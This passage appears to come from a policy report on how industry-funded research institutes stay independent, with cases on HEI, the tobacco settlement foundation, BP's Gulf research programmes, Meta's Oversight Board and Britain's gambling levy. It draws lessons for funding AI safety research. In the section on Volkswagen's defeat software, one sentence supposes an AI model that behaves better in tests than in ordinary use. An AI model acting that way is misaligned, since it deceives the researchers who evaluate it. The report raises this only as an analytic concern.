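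This is probably the best evidence for HEI's design. Industry had asked for a check that might have discredited the basis of an expensive regulation. The check strengthened that basis instead, HEI published the result, and its sponsors kept paying. Other industry groups kept fighting the new limits in court, but by 2002 the courts had upheld the limits on fine particles.

The carmakers had less at stake than cigarette makers would have had in a similar test, because power stations and factories also produce fine particles and shared the cost of tighter limits. The result also suited EPA, the other main sponsor, so it showed that HEI could disappoint industry but left open whether it could do the same to the regulator.

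The political argument also continued after the reanalysis. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed EPA for data from the same two studies. Confidential access to the data had satisfied HEI's sponsors that the numbers were right, but it could not satisfy people who insisted on seeing the data themselves.

### Other unwelcome results

Several of HEI's other findings have hurt one sponsor or the other. In the late 1980s, an HEI study found possible harm from carbon monoxide at levels below the legal limits at the time. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2024* credits this finding with prompting carmakers to develop controls that greatly reduced emissions. This probably overstates the finding's effect, since most new American cars had been built with catalytic converters since the mid-1970s, but the finding was still unwelcome to the industry.

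HEI later funded three studies of air pollution at low concentrations, covering 68 million people in the United States, 8 million in Canada and 25 million in Europe. The studies found links between pollution and ill health at levels the law allowed. The EPA drew on this evidence in February 2024, when it lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry gave HEI $5.27 million in the year to June 2024 and $5.25 million in the next, so the companies evidently did not withdraw their support in response.

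Other findings suited industry better. In one experiment, HEI's researchers exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found no convincing effect on their hearts, although it did harm their lungs. Another team found that short-term local measures against traffic congestion apparently did little to prevent poor birth outcomes, whereas national limits on exhaust probably helped.

The Health Effects Institute's *About HEI* counts more than 390 research projects and 275 full reports, so these cases are a small selection. Most accounts of HEI's successes come from HEI itself.

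### The German carmakers' own research group

In 2007 Volkswagen, Daimler, BMW and the parts maker Bosch founded a research association on transport, the environment and health, known by its German initials, EUGT. It had scientific advisers and paid for work at outside laboratories, but had no government partner. The three carmakers also supported HEI, which operated under very different rules.

In 2014 EUGT paid the Lovelace Respiratory Research Institute in New Mexico to expose ten monkeys to diesel exhaust. The laboratory compared fumes from a recent Volkswagen Beetle with those from an old Ford pickup. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had declared two years earlier that diesel exhaust causes cancer, and the carmakers hoped to show that modern diesel engines were much cleaner. The scientists did not know that Volkswagen had fitted the Beetle with software that reduced its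 emissions during laboratory tests.

EUGT never published the results, and it closed in 2017. The *New York Times* revealed the experiment in January 2018. The carmakers condemned it, and Volkswagen suspended its chief lobbyist. The public was mostly angry about the animals, but the experiment was also bad science, because the company with the most to gain had supplied a car that behaved differently when tested.

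Lovelace also worked on HEI's study of new diesel engines for heavy trucks. The laboratory exposed rats to the engines' exhaust for most of the animals' lives and reported in 2015 that the exhaust had caused no lung tumours. The result was very favourable to engine makers, but it was much more credible than anything EUGT could have produced, because another laboratory had first measured emissions from four manufacturers' engines and HEI's Review Committee examined the findings and published its criticisms. The intermediary and its rules therefore made more difference to the study's credibility than the choice of laboratory.

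HEI's procedure might still have missed software as well hidden as Volkswagen's. Peer reviewers can check how a laboratory measured exhaust, but they may not be able to tell whether the same engine pollutes more on the road. Researchers would face a similar problem if an AI developer gave them a model that behaved better in tests than in ordinary use.

### Priorities, speed and errors

Sponsors' influence over priorities is the easiest part of HEI's design to criticise. Sponsors renew their funding on the basis of the five-year plan, so ignoring their interests in it would be risky for HEI. HEI's new committee on emerging technologies, which will advise on which fuels and vehicles to study, is to include people from industry, government and campaign groups. Carmakers know best what they are about to sell, so it makes sense to ask them, but they may be keener to see a rival's technology investigated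 than their own.

HEI guards against sponsor influence by giving its scientists the final decision and by having sponsors who want different things. This works well when EPA and the carmakers disagree about a question, but less well when both would rather avoid it, for example because the answer would embarrass them both.

HEI is also slow. It formed a committee on shale oil and gas in 2015, launched a research programme in 2019, awarded its first grants in 2022 and published its first full reports in 2025. Competitive selection and two rounds of expert review take time, but researchers can publish journal articles before HEI finishes its own report. HEI can start quickly, though. It invited proposals on air pollution and COVID-19 two months after the WHO declared a pandemic. A delay of a few years may be acceptable in air pollution research, where the same pollutants matter for decades,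 but it would be a serious problem in AI, where companies replace their models within months.

Even slow and careful review does not catch every mistake. In 2000 HEI published a large study of air pollution and daily deaths in American cities, which estimated that deaths rose by 0.41 percent for each 10-microgram increase in coarse and fine particles combined. Two years later the researchers discovered that the default settings of a widely used statistics program had distorted the result. With a different method, the estimate fell to 0.21 percent.

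HEI's reviewers had missed the problem, as had many other scientists who used the program. HEI then arranged for researchers to redo this and other affected studies, and published the revised results with expert commentary in 2003. The correction weakened evidence that EPA had been using, but the link with deaths remained. HEI neither concealed the mistake nor used it to dismiss the whole field, as a sponsor-controlled body could have done.

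The Health Effects Institute (HEI) has been less strict about avoiding policy positions. In February 2024 it titled its notice about EPA's new limit "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard". The title can be read as a statement about evidence rather than an endorsement of the rule, but a carmaker or oil company that opposed the limit could reasonably think HEI had taken EPA's side.

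### Oil and gas

The HEI Energy programme applies the same model to oil and gas. Its *Sponsors* lists EPA, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, the oilfield services company Halliburton and a private foundation. In *Our mission*, HEI Energy promises a board with no ties to sponsors and committees that HEI has vetted for bias. Critics may still worry that oil companies are benefiting from a reputation that HEI earned in its work on cars.

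The first results do not appear biased toward the industry. One team found that oil and gas operations were the main source of air pollution around its study sites in Texas, New Mexico and Colorado. Another found small increases in barium and strontium in water in some areas, linked with leaks or spills. A third suggested that Colorado's requirement that wells be 2,000 feet from homes helps limit harmful exposure. That finding could reassure residents, but it also supports a rule that restricts drilling.

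The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) describes ten studies, all of which measure what people are exposed to through air, noise or water. None measures whether those people become ill. Researchers need good exposure data to study illness properly, but other scientists had been publishing work on birth weight and asthma near wells for years. The programme's first round of grants thus went to a question that is useful but less threatening to its sponsors.

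The next stage will compare the health risks and benefits of different ways of producing energy. A government choosing between gas, coal and wind power needs such comparisons. They may also help an oil company, because gas looks much better when compared with coal than on its own.

A more concrete concern is that HEI's list of people who reviewed work for its energy programme in 2025 includes one employee each from ExxonMobil and the American Petroleum Institute, which both support HEI, and one from EPA. HEI says that its research is "selected, overseen, and reviewed independently" of sponsors. Both may be true, because HEI thanks reviewers for feedback on a variety of projects, and these three may have commented on a literature review or another special report. But HEI should say which work they reviewed, especially since separating sponsors from reviewers is one of its main advantages over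 other intermediaries.

### Who pays now

HEI's accounts show how much the balance between government and industry funding has shifted. The figures are in millions of dollars, for years ending in June.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for core air pollution research | 6.00 | 4.30 | 2.22 |
| EPA contracts for energy research | 3.53 | 2.38 | 5.14 |
| Industry contributions | 5.30 | 5.27 | 5.25 |
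| All revenue | 14.98 | 12.97 | 13.25 |
| All spending | 15.41 | 15.15 | 15.74 |

Across all programmes, EPA supplied 56 percent of HEI's revenue in the latest year and industry 40 percent. However, EPA's energy contracts had more than doubled, while its core grants had fallen by almost half. In the core programme, industry may have contributed as much as $2.36 for every dollar from EPA, though the real ratio is probably lower because the accounts do not separate carmakers' money from oil companies' money. HEI claims only that it "typically receives balanced funding" (*HEI Sponsors*).

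EPA's next grant suggests that the fall in its funding will last, though one year's figures may have been low because the previous grant was about to end. EPA has committed $15 million to HEI's core programme from September 2025 to August 2030, according to HigherGov, a commercial database of federal spending. It gave $25 million for 2015–2020 (EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute*) and another $25 million for the following five years (EPA's *Health Effect Institute (HEI)*). Its average contribution will fall from $5 million a year to $3 million, before adjusting for inflation. If industry keeps paying about what it does now, it could supply almost two thirds of the core money.

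It is also unclear whether EPA has begun to pay. The database records the $15 million as an obligation, meaning the government has committed the money, but shows no payments. HEI's 2025 accounts end two months before the grant began, so the $1.9 million in federal grant spending shown for that year in ProcurementExpress' *Audit 379806*, a copy of the federal audit record, came from the old grant. In autumn 2026, HEI was still inviting applications and planning its 2027 conference, according to the Health Effects Institute's *Announcements*, but industry money or reserves could have paid for that work.

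The new grant came while EPA was cutting research. In spring 2025 the agency cancelled many university grants midway because they no longer matched the government's priorities. In July it confirmed that it would dissolve its Office of Research and Development, which had employed more than 1,500 people (Reilly 2025, *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*). Senators on the committee that oversees the agency's budget said they were "appalled" and demanded a halt.

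That office had long managed EPA's partnership with HEI. The money for the new grant comes from the Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the rules on air pollution. The air office had supported HEI before, and the grant keeps HEI's usual procedures for choosing and reviewing studies. But HEI now depends more directly on officials who have to defend particular regulations or want to repeal them. The federal record also links the grant to the agency's goals of clean air, American energy dominance and jobs in the car industry.

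There is no evidence that EPA cut HEI's grant because of HEI's findings. The agency was reducing its research in general, and it renewed the partnership when it could have ended it. HEI's published procedures have not changed, and all of them can work perfectly while one sponsor pays less.

### When a partner leaves

HEI's rules protect it well against a sponsor that wants to change a result, but they offer almost no protection if a sponsor stops paying. Either EPA or the industry can do that without objecting to any study. Having many contributors helps protect the industry funding. HEI's annual report for 2024 lists 24 vehicle and engine makers and the one for 2025 lists 19, but total industry contributions barely changed. There is no comparable group of funders to make up for the loss of EPA's money.

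Losing EPA would also harm HEI beyond the loss of funding. HEI would become an industry-funded body with unusually good rules, and critics could much more easily compare it with the tobacco council, even if its committees and procedures did not change. If industry left instead, HEI could continue as a small public research programme, though carmakers might no longer accept its findings.

Balanced funding also depends on the government wanting to know about harm. In January 2026 EPA was planning to stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to HealthDay's *EPA May Stop Assessing Health Benefits When Setting Air Pollution Rules* (2026). An EPA spokeswoman said the agency would still consider the effects on health. But a regulator that no longer counts those benefits has less use for an institute that measures them. If the regulator also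 wants looser rules, as the industry does, the two sponsors will no longer have opposing interests, and equal payments will not restore the balance.

HEI is looking for new sponsors, and its 2024 report says a partnership lets them "associate themselves with expertise and leadership". More sponsors would make HEI less dependent on EPA, but this offer also invites companies to pay to be associated with HEI's reputation. New companies would not replace the government as a counterweight to industry. Foundations might, if they gave enough and had no financial interest in the results.

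HEI would not have long to replace a main sponsor that left suddenly. It spent $2.5 million more than it received in the year to June 2025, after a shortfall of $2.2 million the year before. Its net assets fell to $5.9 million. Donors had restricted the use of most of that, and the remaining $2.1 million would cover about seven weeks of spending.

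## Endowed trusts and settlement funds

The Health Effects Institute's rules cannot make its sponsors keep paying. An endowed institute avoids this risk because it already holds capital that the sponsor cannot take back, and it funds its work from the income or by gradually spending the principal. Its directors can then publish a study that damages the sponsor without worrying about next year's funding.

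A sponsor can still influence an endowed institute through the founding documents, which may fix who appoints the board, what the institute studies and what it may publish. These terms can be harder to change than those of a grant, because nobody renegotiates them every few years. An endowment also doesn't give researchers access to the sponsor's data or products. A company that endows an institute voluntarily can ask for favourable terms. In several of the largest cases, however, companies paid because they had been sued, and their opponents helped write the terms.

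### The foundation created by the tobacco settlement

In November 1998, the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits brought by 46 states. Under the Master Settlement Agreement, they accepted limits on marketing, promised the states yearly payments in perpetuity, and dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research. They also agreed to pay for a national foundation to reduce youth smoking and prevent diseases caused by tobacco. The foundation began in 1999 and was soon named the American Legacy Foundation. It has been called Truth Initiative since 2015, according to its *Financial Report* (2025).

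The agreement, in the copy published by the Idaho Attorney General (2018), provided for three kinds of payment to the foundation.

| Payment | Amount | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Base payments | $25 million a year | 1999–2008 |
| Public education fund | $250 million, then $300 million a year | 1999, then 2000–2003 |
| Further public education payments | $300 million a year | From 2004, in any year after the companies in the agreement had held at least 99.05 percent of the cigarette market |

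The first two add up to $1.7 billion, before adjustments for inflation and cigarette sales.

The companies have no say in who runs the foundation. National associations of state attorneys general, governors and legislators each choose two directors from their own members, and these six choose five more with expertise in medicine, child psychology or public health. In *Written Direct*, her testimony as the foundation's president, Healton (2005) stressed that the states had wanted the foundation and had given up part of their own settlement money to pay for it. The foundation therefore owed the companies no gratitude, unlike a charity that depends on their gifts.

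However, the states receive smaller payments when the companies sell fewer cigarettes, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids explains, so six of the 11 directors hold office in governments that lose money if the foundation succeeds. This does not seem to have made the foundation cautious. William Sorrell, Vermont's attorney general, chaired the board while the foundation defended its most aggressive advertisements in court, according to On the Media's *The Truth Hurts*.

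### The market-share condition

The large payments stopped after 2003 because the companies no longer met the market-share condition. The major manufacturers' share of the market fell from 99.6 percent in 1997 to 92 percent in 2003, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *State Attorneys Generals to Guard Tobacco Funds* (2006). The settlement contributed to this decline because the companies raised their prices by 80 percent to cover its cost, and small manufacturers outside the agreement took customers from them by selling cigarettes for as little as $1 a pack (KFF Health News' *‘Upstart’ Tobacco Companies Threaten Major Manufacturers’ Sales, States’ Settlement Payments*).

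The foundation's funding ended because of a formula that took no account of its work, so no company had to object to anything it had done. The Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Smoking Campaign at Issue* reported that the companies were entitled to stop paying. But the formula was badly designed, because near the threshold a tiny loss of market share would save the companies $300 million a year. They lost far more market share than that, so they probably did not do it on purpose, but a company should never be able to gain so much from a small change in a number it can influence.

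About 80 percent of the foundation's money had come from the public education fund. As the payments ran out, Healton publicly urged the companies to "put their money where their mouths are" and keep paying voluntarily, according to Youth Today. The settlement had been meant to spare the foundation from asking the companies for money. Its spending on its main campaign fell from nearly $113 million in 2001 to $62 million when the payments stopped. Adweek's *Legacy Seeks Out New Backing For Campaign* reported that the campaign would end within five years unless the foundation found new money and defeated a lawsuit from Lorillard, then the country's fourth-largest tobacco company.

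### Lorillard's lawsuit

The companies kept some influence over what the foundation could publish. The settlement barred the foundation from lobbying and political activity. It also prohibited using the public education money for "any personal attack on, or vilification of" a person, company or government agency, but did not define either term.

The foundation's "truth" campaign tested this clause from the start. Published research had suggested that rebellious teenagers, who are the most likely to take up smoking, respond best to messages about how companies manipulate them. In one television advertisement, workers dumped 1,200 body bags outside Philip Morris's headquarters to represent the Americans tobacco kills each day (Youth Today (2009)). In a radio advertisement, a dog walker called Lorillard and offered to sell the company his dogs' urine, because urine contains urea, which is also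 found in cigarettes.

Lorillard announced in early 2002 that it would sue the foundation. The foundation went to court first, asking a Delaware judge to rule that Lorillard had no right to sue because the foundation had not been a party to the settlement (California Healthline, *American Legacy Foundation Files Suit Against Lorillard to Preserve ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ads*). Lorillard filed its own suit within days, accusing the foundation of "a campaign of offensive statements" (California Healthline, *Lorillard Tobacco Co. Sues Foundation Over ‘Truth’ Anti-Smoking Ad Campaign*). The foundation won in Delaware's Court of Chancery in August 2005, and Lorillard appealed (Chief Marketer, *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*).

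The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in July 2006. It agreed with Lorillard that the advertisements referred to tobacco companies, and in one case to Lorillard itself. But it used the dictionaries Lorillard had cited to define vilification as a denunciation that is both unfounded and either abusive or slanderous. Lorillard had not disputed the main facts in the advertisements, such as the existence of company reports on teenage smokers. The judges also thought the young people in the advertisements sounded friendly and even helpful.

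The foundation's website had let visitors fill in the blanks of an angry email and send it to tobacco company employees. The lower court did consider these emails personal attacks, but it ordered no remedy. The foundation had already removed the feature, and Lorillard had blocked the messages for less than $1,000. The Supreme Court left the ruling on the emails in place.

The Supreme Court ruled against the foundation on the question the foundation had originally raised. It held that the states had bound the foundation to the settlement when they created it, so tobacco companies may sue it for breaking the terms. A company can therefore challenge what the foundation publishes even if it has no seat on the board and no payment left to withhold. The ability to sue gives the company considerable power even if it loses. The case took more than four years, and the foundation said afterwards that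 the case had "threatened to close the foundation's doors", according to Adweek.

A similar clause would do more damage at a research institute. A court may eventually accept that a true statement is not vilification, but scientists often have to publish before everyone agrees on what is true. A cautious director might soften a paper to avoid years of litigation, and nobody outside the institute would know. An institute that accepts an endowment from an AI developer should refuse any such clause, however narrow it looks.

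### Did the campaign reduce smoking?

If the campaign worked, tobacco companies paid for something that lost them customers. Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, tested this with a national survey of about 50,000 pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12, conducted each spring from 1997 to 2002. The campaign began in February 2000 and reached some of the country's 210 television markets much more than others. The researchers estimated exposure in each market and examined whether smoking was less common where exposure was greater. They adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, local incomes, cigarette prices and state spending on tobacco control.

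The share of pupils who had smoked in the past 30 days fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. The researchers estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6 percent without the campaign, so the campaign accounted for about 22 percent of the decline. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates prevention programmes, equates this to roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. It rates the campaign "promising" and advises some caution about the results.

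Caution is sensible because the advertising was not randomly assigned to television markets, and other influences on teenagers changed in the same years. Smoking was also already falling by 3.2 percent a year before the campaign, although the decline then sped up to 6.8 percent. Healton co-wrote the study while she ran the foundation. *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between youth smoking and a national tobacco*, the conference version, lists her as an author with Farrelly and colleagues. A foundation with an endowment that frees it from its sponsor still has its own reasons to report success.

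The effect may also have been temporary. A later study, *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking*, found no evidence that teenagers who saw the television advertisements in their last year of school were less likely to have started smoking by age 19 or 20.

Tobacco companies ran their own youth campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", in the same period. *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs* (Davis, Farrelly and colleagues, 2009) surveyed the same young people repeatedly. Those who remembered the foundation's advertisements were less likely to intend to smoke or to start, while those who remembered the industry's campaign were more likely to intend to smoke soon. The comparison suggests that control over the message mattered more than the source of the money, although teenagers already curious about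 cigarettes may notice such advertisements more, and one of the researchers worked for the foundation.

### What became of the money

The foundation kept operating after the large payments to it ended because it had saved part of them. In June 2025 it had net assets of $576 million, after deducting debts of $100 million. Its investments were worth $568 million. It spent $107 million that year, including $64 million on advertising and public education and less than $9 million on its research institute. Its investments earned $59 million, but its net assets still fell by $28 million, after falling by $50 million the year before.

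Its net assets could cover more than five years of spending without any new income, so it has far more time than the Health Effects Institute to deal with a loss of funding. But it depends on financial markets instead of a sponsor. After the 2008 financial crisis shrank its reserves, it stopped inviting community groups and others to compete for grants. Depending on markets is safer than depending on a tobacco company because market crashes aren't a response to research findings, but a crash can end a research programme just as quickly.

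By 2016 the states had collected over $112 billion, about 66 times the foundation's scheduled $1.7 billion, and the settlement did not restrict how they spent it. Congress's auditors found that from 2000 to 2005 the states put about 3.5 percent of their settlement money into tobacco control and almost a quarter into covering budget shortfalls. A legislature with a deficit will usually put other needs ahead of research or prevention, even when the money came from claims that tobacco made people ill.

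Florida, which had settled separately, started the original "truth" campaign in 1998 and later dismantled it. Dietz, Westphal and colleagues (2010), in *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media*, found that smoking among young people was still falling in the 2004 survey, the first after the campaign ended. By 2006, however, it had risen significantly among those aged 16 and 17. One state's surveys cannot prove that ending the campaign caused the rise. The national foundation could keep going because no legislature could spend its savings.

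### The flight attendants' institute

A smaller tobacco settlement went mainly to research. Flight attendants who had worked for years in smoke-filled cabins brought a class action against the companies, which agreed in 1997 to pay $300 million for a new Flight Attendant Medical Research Institute. The institute funded research on diseases linked to tobacco smoke, including centres at the University of California, San Francisco and Johns Hopkins University. Flight attendants served as trustees, and scientists advised the institute on applications. The companies had no part in choosing projects.

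Scientists funded by the institute could study second-hand smoke without having to please a tobacco company, unlike those funded by the companies' own Center for Indoor Air Research. But the institute's founders had an interest in the results, because individual flight attendants could still sue over their illnesses and evidence of harm would help their cases. Its research programme therefore deserves the same scrutiny as any other, including of which questions it left out.

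The flight attendants received none of the $300 million directly. Some of them later asked a Florida court to intervene in how the institute was spending it. Endowments often have this problem, because an institute that no longer has to satisfy a sponsor may not have to satisfy anyone else either. Published accounts, fixed terms for trustees and regular outside reviews would restore some accountability.

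### BP and the Gulf of Mexico

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. A month later BP, which was leasing the rig, promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects. BP paid in instalments, so this was not strictly an endowment. But because BP had committed to the whole sum in advance, researchers did not have to win its approval every year.

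BP was also hiring scientists to help with its legal defence. The Mobile *Press-Register* reported in July 2010 that their contracts barred them from publishing or discussing their data for at least three years. That same year, BP accepted almost the opposite terms for the $500 million programme, which became known as the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. Researchers funded by the programme could publish in scientific journals without BP's approval and had to make their data public. Researchers could tell which terms they were being offered only by reading the contract.

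A board of 20 scientists ran the initiative. BP appointed ten, and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a partnership of the five states on the Gulf, appointed the other ten. Rita Colwell, a former director of the National Science Foundation, chaired the board. Outside experts reviewed proposals, and the board chose which to fund. BP also held half the votes at Berkeley's Energy Biosciences Institute, one of the weaker features of that contract. BP's half share probably mattered less here because the members were independent scientists rather than BP staff, and BP had no separate veto over awards.

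Several of the results were unwelcome to BP, but it paid for the full ten years. In 2015 researchers at Florida State University, funded by the initiative, estimated that 6 million to 10 million gallons of the oil were buried in sea-floor sediment. The estimate appeared while BP was still negotiating with the federal and state governments over the damage, and it settled later that year for about $20 billion. In 2020 a team at the University of Miami reported that oil in harmful concentrations had spread well beyond the area visible to satellites. This was embarrassing for BP but much less dangerous, since the settlement was already in force.

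The publication rules could not stop BP from obtaining researchers' correspondence through the courts. In 2012 it used a subpoena to obtain more than 3,000 emails from two scientists at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution who had helped the government estimate how much oil was escaping. The initiative had not paid for that work, but any researcher whose findings may end up in court faces the same risk. A funding agreement could address part of this risk by requiring the sponsor not to demand researchers' private correspondence.

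A second Gulf programme came from the criminal cases over the disaster, in which BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, pleaded guilty. Under their plea agreements, BP paid $350 million and Transocean $150 million to the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. The academy must use the money over 30 years for work on offshore safety, health and the environment in the Gulf. Its Gulf Research Program decides which projects to support, and neither company has a role in running it.

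This design is stronger than the research initiative's on almost every point. The companies chose neither the board nor the subject, and no future payment depends on them. But it is almost impossible to arrange in advance, because it requires a disaster, a prosecution and a guilty plea. The money pays for research on offshore oil because a rig exploded, and the most valuable time to study the risks would have been before the explosion.

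### Meta's Oversight Board

The best-known trust set up by a technology company funds a review board rather than research. Facebook, now Meta, created the Oversight Board to review its choices about which posts to remove. In 2019 the company put $130 million in an irrevocable trust, with trustees who manage the money and oversee the board's administration. Meta cannot take the money back, and the trust can spend it only on the board.

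The board has used this freedom to criticise Facebook. In May 2021 it faulted the company for suspending Donald Trump indefinitely, a penalty that was not in the company's rules. That October it complained that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" about a system that gave special treatment to prominent users. Despite this criticism, Meta added another $150 million in July 2022.

The second payment also shows that the board still depends on Meta for money. Facebook had said that the first $130 million should last for about six years, but it topped up the trust after less than three. Nobody can revoke money that the board already has, but the board will eventually need more, and Meta decides whether to provide it. As each payment runs out, the trustees are in much the same position as a charity that needs its grant renewed. The trust also has no control over the board's powers. Meta must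 carry out the board's rulings on individual posts but may reject its wider recommendations, and in January 2025 it ended its American fact-checking programme without consulting the board.

### How large an endowment has to be

Meta's trust was far too small to support the board permanently. An endowment that is meant to last for ever can usually pay out about 4 to 5 percent of its value each year. If its investments return 7 percent and inflation is 2.5 percent, it can spend roughly 4.5 percent and keep the rest to preserve its buying power. The capital it needs is the yearly budget divided by the payout rate:

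capital = yearly budget ÷ payout rate

An institute that wants to spend $50 million a year therefore needs $1 billion at a payout of 5 percent, or $1.25 billion at 4 percent. Facebook's plan to spend $130 million in six years came to about $22 million a year, which would have required an endowment of roughly $430 million to $540 million. Truth Initiative could spend $23 million to $29 million a year without depleting its present net assets. It spends about four times as much, although it also has some other income.

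An institute can manage with less if it plans to close. The capital needed to pay the same amount at the end of each year, after inflation, is

capital = yearly budget × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) ÷ r

where n is the number of years and r is the return after inflation. At a return of 4 percent, $50 million a year for 20 years requires about $680 million, a little over half of what a permanent endowment would need at the same rate.

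| Yearly budget | Permanent, 5% payout | Permanent, 4% payout | 20 years, then closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $200 million | $250 million | $136 million |
| $50 million | $1 billion | $1.25 billion | $680 million |
| $100 million | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.36 billion |

For AI safety, the 20-year version is probably the better choice. Frontier models change so quickly that research in the next decade is likely to matter more than research in 2060, and a permanent endowment would hold back most of its money for later. The Gulf Research Program has a similar limit of 30 years. A drawback of a fixed lifetime is that researchers may start looking for their next job in the institute's last few years, and their next employer could be the company they are studying.

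These figures assume that costs rise only with general inflation. Salaries and computing bills in AI may well rise faster, so a founder would need to add a margin or accept that the institute will shrink. The sponsor should also pay in cash, because if it pays in its own shares and the institute keeps them, the research budget will rise and fall with the sponsor's share price. Foundations whose wealth is in AI company stock already have this problem.

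## Statutory levies that pay for research

An endowment frees researchers from asking the sponsor for more money, but someone must first persuade or force the sponsor to give a very large sum. A statutory levy spreads the cost by making every firm in an industry pay each year, at a rate and on a base set by law. A legislature can impose one without waiting for a disaster or a lawsuit.

### The parts of a levy

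The law has to specify who pays, at what rate, on what base and to which collector, as well as what the money is for (earmarking) and who decides how to spend it. A firm's bill is the rate multiplied by the base. In Britain, an online casino that kept £10 million of its customers' stakes last year owes 1.1 percent of that, or £110,000.

A statutory levy prevents free-riding by charging every company in the industry. When donations are voluntary, a generous company bears the cost alone while its rivals share the benefit to the industry's reputation. A levy also stops a company from punishing an unwelcome study by withholding its money. The company can still lobby for a lower rate or a friendlier spending body, but it has to persuade the government, and a new rate would change every other firm's bill too. A levy doesn't by itself determine who controls the spending, since a legislature could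 force companies to pay and then let them choose all the research.

Legislators can fix the rate and let the yield vary, as Britain does, or fix the budget and calculate the rates from it. New Zealand's gambling levy, which was set at NZ$76 million for 2022–25, works the second way. Its rates have to reflect the cost of the national strategy on problem gambling and the number of people who seek help because of each type of gambling, as the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) explains. Leaving aside corrections for earlier over- or underpayments, the formula is

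sector's payment = budget × (w₁ × share of gambling spending + w₂ × share of people seeking help)

where the two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, a sector with 30 percent of the spending and 50 percent of the people seeking help pays 40 percent of the budget. This gives the spending body a predictable income and charges more to the firms that do more harm. However, it also gives each sector a reason to dispute how clinics count its customers.

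### Britain's gambling levy

British ministers have had the power to impose a gambling levy since 2005 but first used it in April 2025. For years before that, they relied on voluntary donations to charities such as GambleAware. The government said that many operators had not paid their fair share, and that people believed the industry influenced how charities spent the money. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the rates.

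| Type of licence | Rate |
|---|---|
| Online gambling; gambling software | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Racecourse bookmakers, adult gaming centres, bingo halls | 0.2% |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, makers and suppliers of gambling machines | 0.1% |
| Charity and local authority lotteries, and the firms that run them | 0.1%, on a different base |

Most firms pay the levy on their gross gambling yield (stakes minus winnings) from the previous year. The National Lottery is exempt. Online firms pay the highest rate because some of their products have higher rates of problem gambling and they do not have the cost of running premises. They supplied about 83 percent of the first year's money, according to *Gambling*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Murray, 2025).

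The Gambling Commission sends invoices on 1 September and expects payment before 1 October. A firm that does not pay can lose its licence, according to the Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy* (2025). A charity asking firms for money could not threaten them with anything nearly as serious.

Only 24 percent of the industry respondents who answered the question agreed with how the government originally proposed to charge operators, compared with 60 percent of public health and treatment organisations. The government had planned to put the four largest operators in a separate category, but dropped it after they objected that it would penalise them for having voluntarily given the most. Firms that needed several licences complained of paying twice. The government kept the charge on every licence, because the law required it, but lowered the rate for gambling machine licences. The operators'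 trade body was still unhappy with the tone of the announcement, according to the Racing Post's *Government confirms plans to introduce new £100 million levy on gambling operators*.

The original plan would also have exempted firms with a yield below £500,000, roughly 80 percent of licence holders. The government exempted only firms that owed £10 or less. It expected the levy to raise £90 million to £100 million a year.

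In December 2025 ministers announced that the levy had raised just under £120 million in its first year, subject to final checks. The true figure may be closer to £110 million, because UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees Britain's public research councils, puts the 20 percent share for research at £22.1 million. The difference may be due to refunds that the Gambling Commission promised by the end of February 2026, after deciding that the levy did not cover revenue from customers abroad. Even £110 million is more than twice the £47 million that operators gave GambleAware in 2022–23.

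Half of the money goes to treatment, 30 percent to prevention and 20 percent to research. NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments pay for treatment. The health department's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities runs prevention in England. UKRI controls most of the research money, and the Gambling Commission spends the rest, with a research budget of £2.8 million for 2026–27. The regulations that created the levy do not fix these shares, so ministers could presumably change the shares without another vote in Parliament. They plan to review the whole system by 2030.

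### UKRI's first research awards

Operators have no vote on what UKRI funds. UKRI does not let companies that pay the levy host or receive its gambling research grants, and it tells researchers who want to work with the industry to consult it before they apply. These rules are stricter than those of most of the university energy centres, where the oil companies sat on the board.

UKRI's first call for proposals still angered researchers and campaigners. The call, issued in June 2025, invited bids for a £10 million research centre and listed partnerships with outside organisations, including "industry", as essential. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) quotes Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, as saying that the research themes and the original policy on conflicts of interest "could have been written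 by the gambling industry". He argued that operators have always been comfortable with studies of why particular people become addicted, but much less comfortable with studies of their products and advertising.

UKRI replied that "industry" meant business in general and that nobody had to work with a gambling company. It changed the details of the call seven times in under two months. Its explanation is plausible, since research councils often encourage business partnerships, but a partnership that makes sense in engineering can be a conflict of interest in gambling research. The episode suggests that a public agency can allow industry involvement just by reusing its ordinary rules.

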